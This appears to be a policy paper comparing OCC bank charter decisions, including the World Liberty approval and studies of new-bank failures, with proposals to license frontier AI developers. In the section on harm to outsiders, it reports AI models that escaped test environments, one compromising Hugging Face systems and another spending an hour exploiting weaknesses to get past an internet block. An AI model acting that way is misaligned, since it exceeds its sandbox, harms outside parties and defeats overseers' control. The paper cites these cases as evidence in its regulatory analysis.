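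Precedent matters when an earlier decision leads officials to approve or refuse an applicant they might otherwise have treated differently. Testing for this effect would require refusals as well as approvals, but Zaring's sample contains only approvals. He acknowledges that the boilerplate hides any differences between the applications.

The 2026 letters offer better evidence for part of his claim. When the OCC approved Connectia, it cited its earlier decisions on Ripple, Crypto.com and several others to show that a trust bank may hold digital assets for customers, but it cited none to show how much experience is enough or how reliable a profit forecast must be. Its approvals have therefore produced something like case law on what trust banks may do, but very little on how good an applicant has to be. The OCC began to address applicant quality in its two 2026 refusals.

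An AI regulator would also be tempted to copy its earlier letters, with less justification, because a condition that suited a model trained in 2027 might be useless two years later. The regulator could keep its decisions consistent by explaining how each new applicant differed from the last, though this would take more work than reusing old conditions.

### The president's family applies for a charter

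Vague criteria and approvals that give few reasons matter most when the applicant is politically connected. In January 2026, World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that members of President Trump's family helped to found, applied for a national trust bank charter. The proposed World Liberty Trust Company would issue World Liberty's USD1 stablecoin, manage its reserves and hold digital assets for institutions. The trust company's chairman is Zach Witkoff, whose father is a special envoy for the president.

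In American Banker's *Conflict of interest concerns cloud Trump firm's banking bid*, former FDIC official Todd Phillips said that a Trump-affiliated company's application to a regulator Trump had appointed in itself raised a conflict of interest. In a comment published in February 2026, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which represents more than 700 community organizations, urged the OCC to refuse the charter (NCRC, 2026).

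Two weeks later, a group of senators asked who ultimately owned the proposed bank. According to the letter, the public part of the application named only a holding company, WLTC Holdings (Office of Senator Reed, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the OCC to delay its review. The Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, refused, and Warren called the review "a sham" (American Banker, *OCC won't delay World Liberty Financial charter review*).

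The OCC granted World Liberty preliminary conditional approval on 14 August. According to Fox Business' *Trump-linked World Liberty crypto venture gets preliminary approval from currency comptroller* (2026), much of the approval letter answered objections about the Trump family's conflicts of interest, foreign investment and favouritism. The OCC accepted none of them as grounds for refusal. It wrote that "career OCC staff" had reviewed the application against the usual legal and policy requirements.

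ABC News' *Trump-linked crypto venture World Liberty Trust granted bank status in unprecedented move* (2026) described the approval as the first for a company owned by a sitting president's family. According to World Liberty Financial's website, an entity affiliated with Trump and certain relatives has a 38 percent stake. A White House spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest, saying the president's assets are in a trust that his children manage. ABC News noted that a blind trust would normally have an independent trustee.

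The OCC took one unusual precaution. Ledger Insights' *OCC grants World Liberty Trust a preliminary trust charter, with notable smallprint* reports that three indirect investors signed "passivity commitments". Eric Trump signed one of them. The investors promised not to seek board seats, propose directors, try to influence the managers or use confidential information. If any investor holds more than 9.9 percent, the managers vote the excess.

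These promises limit the family's influence over the bank. The critics were mainly worried about the president's influence over the OCC, which the promises do not address. The family can also still profit if the bank does well.

The timing does not suggest that the OCC favoured World Liberty. The approval took about seven months, within the six to eight that Bisanz, the banking lawyer, considers normal, though Augustus waited less than five. The OCC had also approved stablecoin plans from companies with no ties to the family. But the public cannot check whether World Liberty's managers, capital and forecasts were as good as those of other successful applicants, because the evidence is in the confidential file. The OCC's practice of explaining approvals only briefly is most harmful in cases like this one, where political favouritism is a concern.

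The reference to career staff is only partly reassuring. Career examiners can review an application honestly, but they still know who appointed the head of their agency. Federal law bars the Treasury Secretary from intervening in a matter before the Comptroller, but it protects much less against the president, who can remove the Comptroller as long as he tells the Senate why. An application from the president's relatives would raise the same suspicion under almost any procedure that left the final decision to someone he could dismiss.

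Some applicants for AI licences may have financial ties to the president, a member of Congress or a senior official. Congress could reduce political influence in such cases by giving them to a panel whose members serve fixed terms, although the courts have become less willing to protect officials from removal. A simpler rule would require the regulator to publish its full findings on every criterion for these applicants.

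### Racing to finish before the next president

Applicants seem to believe that the outcome depends on who is in office. Companies seeking to offer digital asset services filed a dozen applications for new or converted national charters between early January and mid-June 2026, according to Stewart. Michele Alt of Klaros Group described "a race to the courthouse" to get applications filed and processed during this administration.

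A new president takes office in January 2029. If a charter takes 18 to 20 months from filing to final approval, as Bisanz's estimates imply, an applicant needs to file by about the middle of 2027 to be reasonably sure of finishing before then. A conditional approval alone might not be enough, as it wasn't for Protego.

The OCC conditionally approved Protego's trust bank in February 2021, two weeks after President Biden's inauguration, but the approval never became final. Zaring quotes an account in which the OCC turned the company down on a technicality it had not mentioned before. On 13 February 2026, the OCC conditionally approved a new proposal from Protego's holding company (*Application to Charter National Digital Trust Company*, 2026). This sequence would make any applicant nervous about leaving its final approval to the next administration, although Protego's second application, five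 years later, may simply have been better.

The OCC also changed its position more openly. In November 2021 it retreated from earlier letters that had welcomed cryptocurrency custody and stablecoins, and stressed that it "retains discretion" to decide what counts as trust business under federal law, as Zaring recounts. By 2026 it was approving such businesses regularly. Congress had passed the GENIUS Act in the meantime, which explains some of the change for stablecoins but much less of it for custody, where the OCC still relies mainly on a 1978 statute.

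Voters are entitled to a change of policy when they elect a new president, and one Comptroller can be more open to cryptocurrency than another without being corrupt. But when policy can reverse every four years, companies have a reason to file before they are ready. AI developers would feel this pressure more strongly. If founders expected the next administration to be stricter, they might start a large training run early, while the more lenient one was still in office, and have less time to prepare their security.

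### The June 2026 restrictions on AI models

Two months before the World Liberty decision, federal officials restricted AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far less procedure. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable under export control law, which lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or, in many cases, shares it with foreigners in the United States. The whole public may have lost access because a company serving customers online cannot easily tell which of them are foreign.

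OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 in response to a request. The president's executive order had called only for a voluntary framework, so the company could apparently have declined. But OpenAI had a strong reason to agree after what had just happened to Anthropic.

Officials had published no test for deciding which AI models were too dangerous to release, so it was unclear what standard the models had failed. Export control law refers to national security and foreign policy, which could cover almost any powerful technology.

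Anthropic had some formal options. Before the Commerce Department refuses an export licence, it normally tells the applicant why, as far as secrecy allows, and gives the applicant 20 days to respond. The applicant can later appeal to an Under Secretary of Commerce. That procedure covers decisions on licence applications, so it is less useful to a company that objects to needing a licence at all.

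Most export control decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, so courts would not have provided the kind of review the Supreme Court described in *Camp v. Pitts*. A company could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. OpenAI would have had even less to challenge because it had received a request, not an order.

Neither restriction was permanent. The administration reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 in July, and Anthropic now offers a newer Fable model to the public. But without published standards, other developers could learn little from the two cases.

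| | OCC charter decision | Export controls on Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | National Bank Act | Export control law | None, because compliance was voluntary |
| What officials judged | A company before it opened | Two existing models | One model before general release |
| Criteria | Published, but loosely worded | National security and foreign policy, with no published test for AI models | None published |
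| Reasons | Required for a refusal | Normally required for refusing an export licence | Not required |
| Appeal within the agency | Ombudsman | Under Secretary of Commerce, for decisions on licence applications | None |
| Court review | Whether the record supports the decision | Mostly limited to constitutional claims and excess of power | No formal decision to review |
| Outcome | Approval, or refusal with a right to apply again | Temporary loss of public access | Limited release, then a general launch |

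This de facto licensing lacked most of what makes licensing tolerable to companies that need a licence. Even World Liberty's critics had a comment period, a letter answering them and signed commitments they could read. If the administration had wanted to punish one AI company or help its rival, outsiders would have had much less information to judge by.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Commerce Department, because regulators can take months over a charter application but may need to act quickly on a dangerous model. Officials may also have had secret evidence about what the models could do. The nearest banking equivalent is the temporary order that the OCC can issue, without a prior hearing, to stop a bank from doing something likely to cause serious damage. The bank must obey at once but has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend the order, and export control law gives AI developers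 no comparable right.

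## What bank entry controls have achieved and what they have cost

Published reasons and fair appeals would have limited value if the entry examination did no good. The examination can keep out banks that would have failed, but it can also keep out banks that would have served customers well. Economists have studied both effects for decades, but they know much more about the banks that regulators let in than about those kept out.

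### How often new banks fail

*For How Long Are Newly Chartered Banks Financially Fragile?* (DeYoung 2000) tracked 1,664 American banks that opened between 1980 and 1985 for 14 years, alongside 2,047 small banks in the same local markets that were at least 20 years old. *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks* (Lee and Yom 2016), a study done at the FDIC, made a similar comparison for 1,042 community banks chartered between 2000 and 2008, many of which were only a few years old when the financial crisis began.

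| Study | Group | Failed | Merged or closed without failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung | New banks, opened 1980–85 | 23% | 46% |
| DeYoung | Small established banks | 8% | 39% |
| Lee and Yom | New banks, chartered 2000–08 | 12.8% | 19.7% |
| Lee and Yom | Small established banks | 4.9% | 25.3% |

In both studies, new banks failed two and a half to three times as often as established ones. The lower failure rates in the second study do not show that examiners had improved, partly because Lee and Yom counted outcomes only up to September 2014, when the youngest banks were about six years old.

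All the new banks had passed a chartering agency's examination, including the many that later failed. Yet seven out of eight banks in the later study had not failed by 2014, despite the worst financial crisis in decades. We would need to know how many would have failed without the examination before crediting it with that result.

The failures in the later study were fairly cheap to resolve. Lee and Yom put the cost for the 133 failed banks at $8.9 billion, or about $67 million each. These banks made up 27 percent of all bank failures from 2008 to 2015 but only 14.3 percent of the cost. Resolving a single large lender, IndyMac, cost more than $12 billion. In September 2015, 634 of the new banks were still in business, with $214 billion in loans.

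### Why banks fail years after passing the examination

DeYoung found that new banks were at first less likely to fail than established ones. After about four years they were equally likely to fail, and after about eight years they were twice as likely. The survivors then gradually became as safe as other small banks.

A new bank's capital ratio can fall sharply mainly because the bank grows. Suppose a bank has $20 million of capital and $40 million of assets at the end of its first year, for a capital ratio of 50 percent. Over the next few years it loses $2 million and grows to $200 million in assets. Its ratio is now 9 percent, although nobody has broken a rule or misled an examiner. Growth like this is normal. In Lee and Yom's sample, the median new bank grew by between 169 and 246 percent in its first year, depending on when it opened, while the median established bank grew by less than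 7 percent.

The bank's loans are also getting older. Borrowers rarely default in the first few months, so DeYoung's typical new bank had no problem loans in its first year. By the third or fourth year it had about as many problem loans as an established bank, but its profits were still lower. So if a recession comes in the fifth year, the bank has already used up its extra capital and does not yet earn enough to replace it.

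A new bank's risk of failure depended heavily on when it opened. Bank failures peaked in 1988 and 1989, when the banks that had opened in 1984 and 1985 were about four years old. The estimated failure rate of these banks peaked at about twice that of established banks. Banks that had opened in 1980 and 1981 failed at about the same rate as established ones. DeYoung attributes this difference to the older group having had more time to mature before the trouble started, though examiners may have been more lenient during the rush of applications in the mid-1980s.

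Failure rates also varied widely by state. In Lee and Yom's study, 42 of the 112 banks in Georgia failed, compared with 23 of 118 in Florida and eight of 123 in California. Nationally, the new banks that failed had lent heavily for construction and land development. An examiner in 2005 could have seen that a bank planned to lend to builders around Atlanta, but would have had to foresee the collapse in property prices to know how dangerous this was.

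Early profits did not show which new banks would fail either. Five years before failing, those banks had higher median earnings relative to assets than the new banks that survived or merged. Their finances began to deteriorate only about three years before they failed, so an earlier check of their profitability would have wrongly reassured a regulator.

The OCC's conditions on Augustus and Erebor last for three years after opening. On DeYoung's timetable, they will end about a year before a typical new bank becomes as likely to fail as an established one, and well before the most dangerous period. The FDIC responded to this problem in 2009 by requiring new banks to follow their business plans for seven years instead of three (Adams and Gramlich 2014, *Where Are All the New Banks?*). It returned to three years in 2016, after some in the industry blamed the longer period for discouraging new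 banks.

### Does a harder test prevent failures?

During the 1980s the OCC approved new banks more readily than many states did. It let competition determine whether a town could support another bank, while many states refused a charter if they thought existing banks met local needs. If the states' extra test had kept out weak banks, new national banks should have failed more often than new state banks. DeYoung found no significant difference in failure rates after accounting for the banks' location, size and finances.

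This is the closest these studies come to a trial comparing strict and lenient entry rules. It is good evidence against asking whether a community needs another bank, but it provides little evidence about background checks or interviews with managers, because both kinds of regulator used them.

The case for requiring plenty of capital is stronger. DeYoung found that new banks with less capital at the end of their first year were more likely to fail over the next 13 years, but he found no such link for established banks. He saw this as support for the higher minimums that regulators imposed on new banks in the 1990s. However, founders who can raise a lot of money may also be better managers, which would explain part of the link. If so, forcing weaker founders to raise more would reduce failures by less than the figures suggest.

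DeYoung's statistical model also indicates that a regulator can learn more about a new bank after its first year than at entry. Ten of the 17 factors he tested helped to predict whether a new bank would survive, compared with four of 15 for established banks. Several of the ten, including loan quality and profits, came from the bank's accounts at the end of its first year, so an examiner could not have seen them when the bank applied for its charter.

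Some entry rules backfired. Some states prohibited the sale of new banks for several years, supposedly to deter speculators from applying for charters they meant to sell. New banks in those states were more likely to fail, probably because a struggling bank could not sell itself to a stronger one. *De Novo Bank Exit* (DeYoung 2003) describes the evidence on rules meant to make new banks less fragile as mixed.

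### The applicants nobody can follow

Suppose two regulators each receive 70 applications, approve 50 and refuse 20. Six of each regulator's approved banks fail, or 12 percent. If the refused applicants had been approved, 15 of the first regulator's would have failed, compared with only two of the second's. The first regulator is a much better judge of banks, but their published records are identical.

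Researchers cannot tell from failure rates which of these regulators the American agencies resemble, because they have no financial records for banks that never opened and no names for people who gave up before applying. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the process deters potential applicants. Some of them would probably have run bad banks, and a difficult process may usefully discourage them. It may equally discourage careful people who have other ways to earn a living.

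Supervision after opening is one of two other policies that make the effect of the entry examination hard to isolate. When DeYoung wrote, Federal Reserve examiners visited new banks under their supervision every six months and established ones every 12 to 18 months. A new bank might therefore have survived because an examiner stopped a bad lending programme in its second year, and the entry examination would get undeserved credit.

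Deposit insurance has the opposite effect, because a weak bank can attract insured savers with a slightly higher interest rate. Lee and Yom found that the new banks that failed had relied more on brokered deposits, which middlemen collect from savers and place with banks that want to grow. Without insurance, some of those banks might have grown more slowly or never opened.

### How many banks did regulation prevent?

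Estimating how many banks entry controls kept out is easier than judging whether those banks should have opened. Between 1921 and 1935, the number of banks opening each year averaged about 1.7 percent of the existing total, leaving out 1933 and 1934, when many closed banks reopened. The Banking Act of 1935 then required federal agencies to consider whether a community needed a new insured bank. From 1936 to 1962, the average fell to 0.7 percent.

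Sam Peltzman concluded in *Entry into Commercial Banking* (1965) that regulation had cut the rate of entry by at least half. With about 14,000 banks in the country, a difference of one percentage point in the entry rate is 140 banks a year, or nearly 3,800 over the whole period.

That total is an upper estimate because other things changed around the same time as the Act. The Depression had ruined many banks and presumably frightened investors, and federal deposit insurance began only two years before the Act. Linda and Franklin Edwards argued in 1974 that Peltzman had also overstated the effect, because he treated bank profits as independent of regulation even though keeping rivals out raises profits. They still agreed that the controls had substantially reduced entry.

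Later events support them. James Saxon became Comptroller in November 1961 and approved charters more freely. Over the next two decades, entry averaged about the same rate as before 1936, although it fluctuated sharply.

Many of the 3,800 missing banks might have failed, as thousands of small banks did in the 1920s, when entry was easy. The number of banks is also an imperfect measure of how much banking a community gets. New York's free banking law of 1838 let founders open a bank without a special act of the legislature. Bodenhorn (2004), in *Free Banking and Bank Entry in Nineteenth-Century New York*, found that more banks opened than in other states, but that the total capital invested in banking did not increase significantly. The law required banks to back their notes with bonds, which reduced their profits and made them less attractive to investors.

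There is better evidence that new banks meet a real demand. Lee and Yom found that new banks were more likely to open in counties where existing banks had recently merged. They attribute this to large or distant owners often cutting back on lending to small businesses, which new local banks then provide. An average county had a 1.64 percent chance of gaining a new bank in any year, and they estimated from their model that the chance would have been about 15 percent lower without mergers. Refusing a charter in a county with recent mergers could leave a small business without a lender that knows it well.

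Comparisons between countries suggest that entry controls may also make banking less stable. James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine surveyed bank regulation in 107 countries and reported in 2004 that major banking crises were more likely where governments limited the entry of foreign banks. Those governments may also have managed their banking systems badly in other ways, so the limits may not have caused the crises. A ban on foreign banks is also very different from an examination that they can pass, as Nubank did.

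### Why so few banks opened after 2008

An average of more than 130 new banks opened each year from 1976 to 2009, but only four opened in total from 2010 to 2015. Many bankers and politicians blamed the decline on the rules that followed the financial crisis. Adams and Gramlich, two Federal Reserve economists, tested this explanation with data on every American county.

Adams and Gramlich estimated how bank entry depended on interest rates, population, incomes and similar conditions. Their model also included a variable set to 0 before 2010 and 1 afterwards, to capture anything else that had changed. They then used the model to predict how many new banks there would have been if only the economic conditions had changed, and how many if only that variable had.

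| Economic conditions | Post-2010 switch | Predicted new banks a year | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Off | 136 | |
| 2013 | Off | 34 | 75% |
| 2006 | On | 9 | 94% |

The weak economy and low interest rates would have prevented about three quarters of new banks even if no rule had changed. Low rates hurt new banks in particular because they have no older loans at higher rates. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause alone would have deterred most founders.

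Regulation does not necessarily explain the remaining quarter, because the switch covers new rules but also investors' fear after the crisis and any unusual effect of interest rates close to zero. Adams and Gramlich could conclude only that regulation alone might have caused anywhere from none of the fall to about 94 percent of it. They also found that existing banks, which did not have to pass an entry examination, greatly reduced their expansion into new areas too, which suggests that rules aimed at new banks were not the only cause.

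Later events cast some doubt on the interest-rate explanation. By July 2023 the Federal Reserve had raised its main rate above 5 percent and the economy had been growing for most of a decade, yet only nine new banks received charters that year. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) found in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* that new banks averaged fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024, compared with 185 a year from 1960 to 2006.

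Jones and colleagues attribute the recent decline mainly to technology. Online banking lets large banks serve customers far from any branch, so small newcomers have an advantage in fewer places. This is plausible, but the statistical evidence is thin. They had one national figure for each of 64 years, and measured technology by investment in computers and software, which grew enormously over that time. Anything else that grew steadily could produce a similar result.

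They also estimated the effect of looser rules. Under 2023 conditions, the model predicts 16 new banks a year. The article gives two figures for the effect of a large cut in both starting capital and general regulation: 13 more banks a year in one place, and five or six in another. The first fits the other results better, because the two cuts would add seven and four banks if made separately, and their effects compound. Even with 13 more, the total would be 29 a year, far below 185.

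The model covers traditional banks, so it misses most of the recent increase in charter applications. Comptroller Gould said in December 2025 that the OCC had received 14 applications for new banks that year, nearly as many as in the previous four years combined. By late July 2026, it had approved more than two dozen charters that year. Many were for trust banks that will not lend to local businesses, and most of the approvals were conditional, so these figures are not comparable with the nine banks of 2023. The increase does suggest that a regulator's attitude can still change how many people apply.

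### Easier entry under the 2026 housing law

Congress has decided that there are too few new community banks. It included several remedies in its *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026), which is mostly about homebuilding. The House passed the final version by 358 votes to 32, and it became law on 11 July without the president's signature, according to Orrick's *21st Century ROAD to Housing bill becomes law without president’s signature* (2026).

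Miller (2026), a lawyer at Krieg DeVault, summarises the two most important changes. The federal banking agencies may write rules that give qualifying community banks two years to reach the full capital requirement. During its first two years, a qualifying new bank may ask to depart from its approved business plan. The agency must answer within a set period, and if it refuses, it must explain why and suggest changes that would win approval.

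Section 907 of the Act requires the agencies to review their application forms and, where practicable, collect information from other parts of government instead of from the applicant. An applicant can request a caseworker to explain the process and act as the main contact. Recently approved banks can volunteer as mentors. Each agency must report to Congress on its progress every year, but the section does not require it to report how many applicants withdrew or why.

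Most of the community bank provisions require the agencies to act by 11 July 2027, according to the homebuilders' trade association NAHB (*ROAD to Housing’s Community Bank Provisions Broaden Builder Financing Options*, 2026). Until then, it is too early to say how much easier entry will become.

The caseworkers and simpler forms carry little risk because they reduce the cost of applying without changing who qualifies. The capital phase-in, which resembles the stepped ratio proposed by the ICBA, a community bankers' association, is harder to judge. It could leave a bank with less capital at the end of its first year, and DeYoung found that low capital at that point predicted failure. The agencies could limit the danger by allowing the phase-in only for banks that grow slowly.

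### Lessons for an AI regulator

None of these studies is about AI, and a bank failure is a poor model for an AI accident. But some of the findings are about how examiners learn, and those should apply to other industries.

A regulator should expect an entry examination to reveal least about the period when a company is most dangerous. New banks became risky after they had grown, just as a new AI developer would become risky after it had trained a powerful model. The company with 80 staff and no model would probably be safest on the day it received its licence. If its licence conditions expired after three years, as the OCC's often do, they might end just as its models became dangerous. It would make more sense to tie the conditions to events, such as a training run ten times larger than the last one, and to examine the company again soon after it finishes its first model.

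The bank studies also give a reason to avoid questions with no clear connection to safety, such as the states' test of whether a town needed another bank. An AI regulator that asked whether the country needed another frontier developer could easily repeat that mistake, and would help established firms.

IndyMac's failure cost more than those of all the failed new banks in Lee and Yom's study combined, which shows the danger of concentrating on newcomers. If existing companies have the most capable AI models, examining only new developers would miss the largest risk.

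Bank regulators can also accept some failures, because an insurance fund can pay for them and the surviving banks are useful. Nobody would accept a 12.8 percent rate of catastrophic accidents among AI developers. That is a reason for a stricter standard, but examiners would be no better at telling good applicants from bad ones.

An AI regulator would also find it much harder to learn whether its examination worked. If it licensed 50 developers and none had a serious accident, the true risk could still be as high as 6 percent per developer, by a standard statistical calculation that treats the developers as independent. DeYoung could compare thousands of banks, but an AI regulator receiving five or ten applications a year would need at least five years to license 50 developers.

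An AI regulator could make better use of the few cases it had. Before each decision, examiners could record the probability that the applicant would have serious security failures, and the regulator could later compare these forecasts with what its inspectors found. It could assign applications to examiners at random, so that researchers could see whether companies approved by lenient examiners had more incidents than those approved by strict ones. It could also track refused applicants that went on to build smaller models without a licence. Bank regulators have decades of applications on file and could have tried most of these methods already.

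## Should new AI developers need a licence? The argument premise by premise

Congress would have to create an AI regulator before anyone could study its decisions. Most proposals are for having someone test the models, and few would create a regulator that judges new companies.

The idea of licensing AI developers predates the current bills. Anderljung and colleagues made an early academic case for it in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), citing banking as one of the high-risk industries where a company needs the government's permission first. They discussed requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one, and noted that a government could license either the activity or the company. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and lighter measures seemed inadequate.

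### Who wants a licence and who does not

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI, is the proposal closest to a bank charter. It calls for an independent federal commission that would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first before a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to show how it would manage the risks and shut down a dangerous system. Data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need the second, and companies building applications on a licensed model would need the third. The data centre licence would apply very widely, since 100 chips of the kind in the earlier example can perform 10¹⁷ operations a second.

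In a Brookings Institution article, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) also favour licensing, but they would license each frontier model. Approved private auditors would examine the model against standards from a neutral technical agency, and a government body would issue the licence.

Others prefer an industry body under federal supervision, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokerages pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and passing would become compulsory once the tests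 had proved reliable. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, wants Congress to make membership compulsory for frontier developers.

FINRA also reviews a new brokerage's managers, finances and plans for supervising staff before deciding whether it may open. Neither Hassabis nor Thomas proposes a comparable review of new AI developers. The closest measure in Hassabis's plan would encourage the leading companies to vet their own key personnel.

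Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. Officials then circulated a draft executive order, which stalled (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

Two of the main opponents would leave safety to the companies and the courts. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), an article for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that government vetting would add little security and protect established companies. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, rejects government approval of AI but is friendlier to an industry body. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's idea and preferred it to direct regulation.

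A licensing requirement as strict as a bank charter looks unlikely to become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals for regulating frontier models failed while more moderate ones passed into law. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that even Amodei's plan, which contains no entry licence, was received coolly outside Anthropic.

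### The five premises

An unfit developer, for this purpose, is one that lacks the honesty, skill or controls to contain the models it plans to train. The case for an entry licence then needs five premises:

1. An unfit developer can do serious harm to people outside the company.
2. Its unfitness shows before it starts to operate.
3. A public examiner can recognize that unfitness.
4. Keeping unfit developers out is worth the loss of competition.
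5. The licence requirement reaches the companies that create the danger.

Banking provides evidence on how much an examiner can see in advance, what an experienced examiner can do with that information, and how much entry controls reduce competition. It cannot show how much harm an AI developer might do or which developers are dangerous, so the first and last premises need evidence from AI itself.

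### Harm to people outside the company

Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from OpenAI, one of the most experienced developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when they escaped from the test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Kahn describes another OpenAI model, still unreleased, that was instructed to post its results on GitHub, a public site for code. The test environment blocked access to the wider internet, so the model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses until it got through.

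*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a November 2026 announcement from the Governor of California, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A developer can therefore harm outsiders before it sells anything.

But OpenAI knows far more about containing models than a start-up would, and its models escaped anyway. One could conclude that capable models are dangerous whoever trains them, and that the government should license models instead of companies. The best reply is that a company less skilled at containment would presumably do worse with an equally capable model. OpenAI also told the public and European regulators about the Hugging Face incident, whereas a dishonest company might have kept quiet. This reply is plausible, but nobody has yet compared incidents at well-run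 and badly run developers.

The harm so far also seems limited. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the Hugging Face incident was far below the threshold for catastrophe in American bills, which CSIS gives as more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The absence of a catastrophe does not refute the premise, which is about what an unfit developer could do, but it does make the case depend on forecasts.

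A newcomer's model might be too weak to do much damage, particularly if stronger models had already helped to fix the software flaws it could find. This is less reassuring than it was a year ago because, according to Kahn, the Chinese start-up Moonshot almost matched the best OpenAI and Anthropic models with its Kimi K3 in July, much sooner than many people expected. Fixing software flaws also would not protect anyone from a biological weapon.

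An alternative to licensing is to let courts deal with the harm. Lyons argues that developers know their own models best and have commercial reasons to be careful. He notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April without any government order. Lawsuits would strengthen those incentives and gradually show which practices cause injury. Sacks also wants product liability to discipline developers, and the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

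Liability works badly against a company that cannot pay. The 80-person company in the earlier example would have about $600 million left after its planned spending. If its model did $1 billion of damage, at least $400 million of the victims' losses would go unpaid, and the founders would have had little financial reason to worry about that shortfall. A law could make developers buy insurance, but an insurer would want to know who ran security, where the money came from and how the company would stop a training run. This would be an entry examination too, with the advantage that the examiner had money at stake. Insurers would probably also limit their payments to well below the cost of a catastrophe.

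### What shows before training begins

An examiner can detect some kinds of unfitness early. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a licence to develop AI could require adequate security against theft, a register of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. An examiner can check for these before the company has a model. Banking experience supports this part of the premise, since the OCC found serious faults in the applications from Wise and bunq without seeing either proposed bank operate.

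A new company's early record may have little to do with its later problems. Most of the new banks that failed did so years after passing their examinations, and their early profits did not predict the failures.

The frontier developers' safety frameworks raise the same doubt. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complied with California's law by publishing a document that described its precautions only in cursory, general terms. An examiner could have objected to it immediately. But xAI may take precautions that it doesn't describe, and OpenAI's models escaped even though the larger developers generally publish fuller frameworks. To learn whether cursory frameworks predict incidents, researchers would have to compare many companies' frameworks with their later safety records, and there are not yet enough companies.

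The premise becomes more convincing if the regulator promises only to check an applicant's present circumstances. Anderljung and colleagues mention the Federal Select Agent Program, under which most people who want to keep certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the US government, pass a security risk assessment and accept inspections. Officials can check whether the person is barred from holding the material and whether the laboratory can keep it locked up, without having to predict how a scientist will behave in five years.

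An AI examiner could make similar checks before training. However, the owner of a germ usually knows roughly what it can do, while the developer of a model has to find out. The checks would catch a company with no security staff or a founder with a record of hiding incidents, but not a competent founder who later skipped a test because a rival was about to release a better model. The second premise is therefore true of missing basic precautions, but only partly true of bad judgement.

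### A regulator with few companies to compare

The OCC has judged bank founders since the Civil War and can compare a new bank with thousands of others. An AI regulator would have hardly any developers to compare a new one with, since Khan puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five.

Suppose an examiner ranks an applicant against five established developers on ten unrelated measures, such as the share of staff who work on security. An applicant no different from the others would have a one in six chance of coming last on any one measure, and an 84 percent chance of coming last on at least one of the ten. A bank examiner with 1,000 comparable banks could instead look for applicants in the worst 1 percent, where an ordinary bank would have only about a 10 percent chance of landing on at least one of ten such measures. An AI examiner would therefore learn very little from the kind of comparison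 with other lenders that counted heavily against bunq.

Lyons has a more basic objection, that an official certificate for a language model would give "at most a false sense of security". A drug's risks are bounded and measurable because its chemistry is fixed, but a language model can respond to an almost infinite range of inputs, and even developers with full access to their own models cannot predict all the models' failures.

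This is a strong argument against certifying models as safe, but an entry examiner would not do that. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, recommends certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead, because a test result applies only to one version of a model at one time.

Officials who judge processes and people could abuse that power. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that officials who vet AI models would punish companies they disliked. He adds that the Food and Drug Administration at least has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks. A judgement about a founder leaves more room for abuse than a test result does. An AI law could reduce this danger by letting officials refuse a licence only for listed facts, such as a false statement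 or a repeated failure to stop a trial run, though a fixed list has the drawbacks of any checklist.

Licensing would also require qualified examiners. Nguyen and colleagues call people who can test frontier models the scarcest resource, and say this expertise is increasingly found in private companies. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. Fifty of them would use up half of the $100 million a year that the draft Great American AI Act would authorize for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. Thomas doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much.

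Political suspicion makes recruitment harder. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. If experience at a leading developer disqualifies candidates, there are few experts left to recruit.

Bullock proposes addressing the shortage by building federal expertise now, because a government cannot do it in a few months once an emergency has begun. An entry examination would be a manageable place to start. Five or ten applications a year would not require a large staff, and much of the work could be done by security engineers, accountants and investigators, who are easier to hire than frontier researchers.

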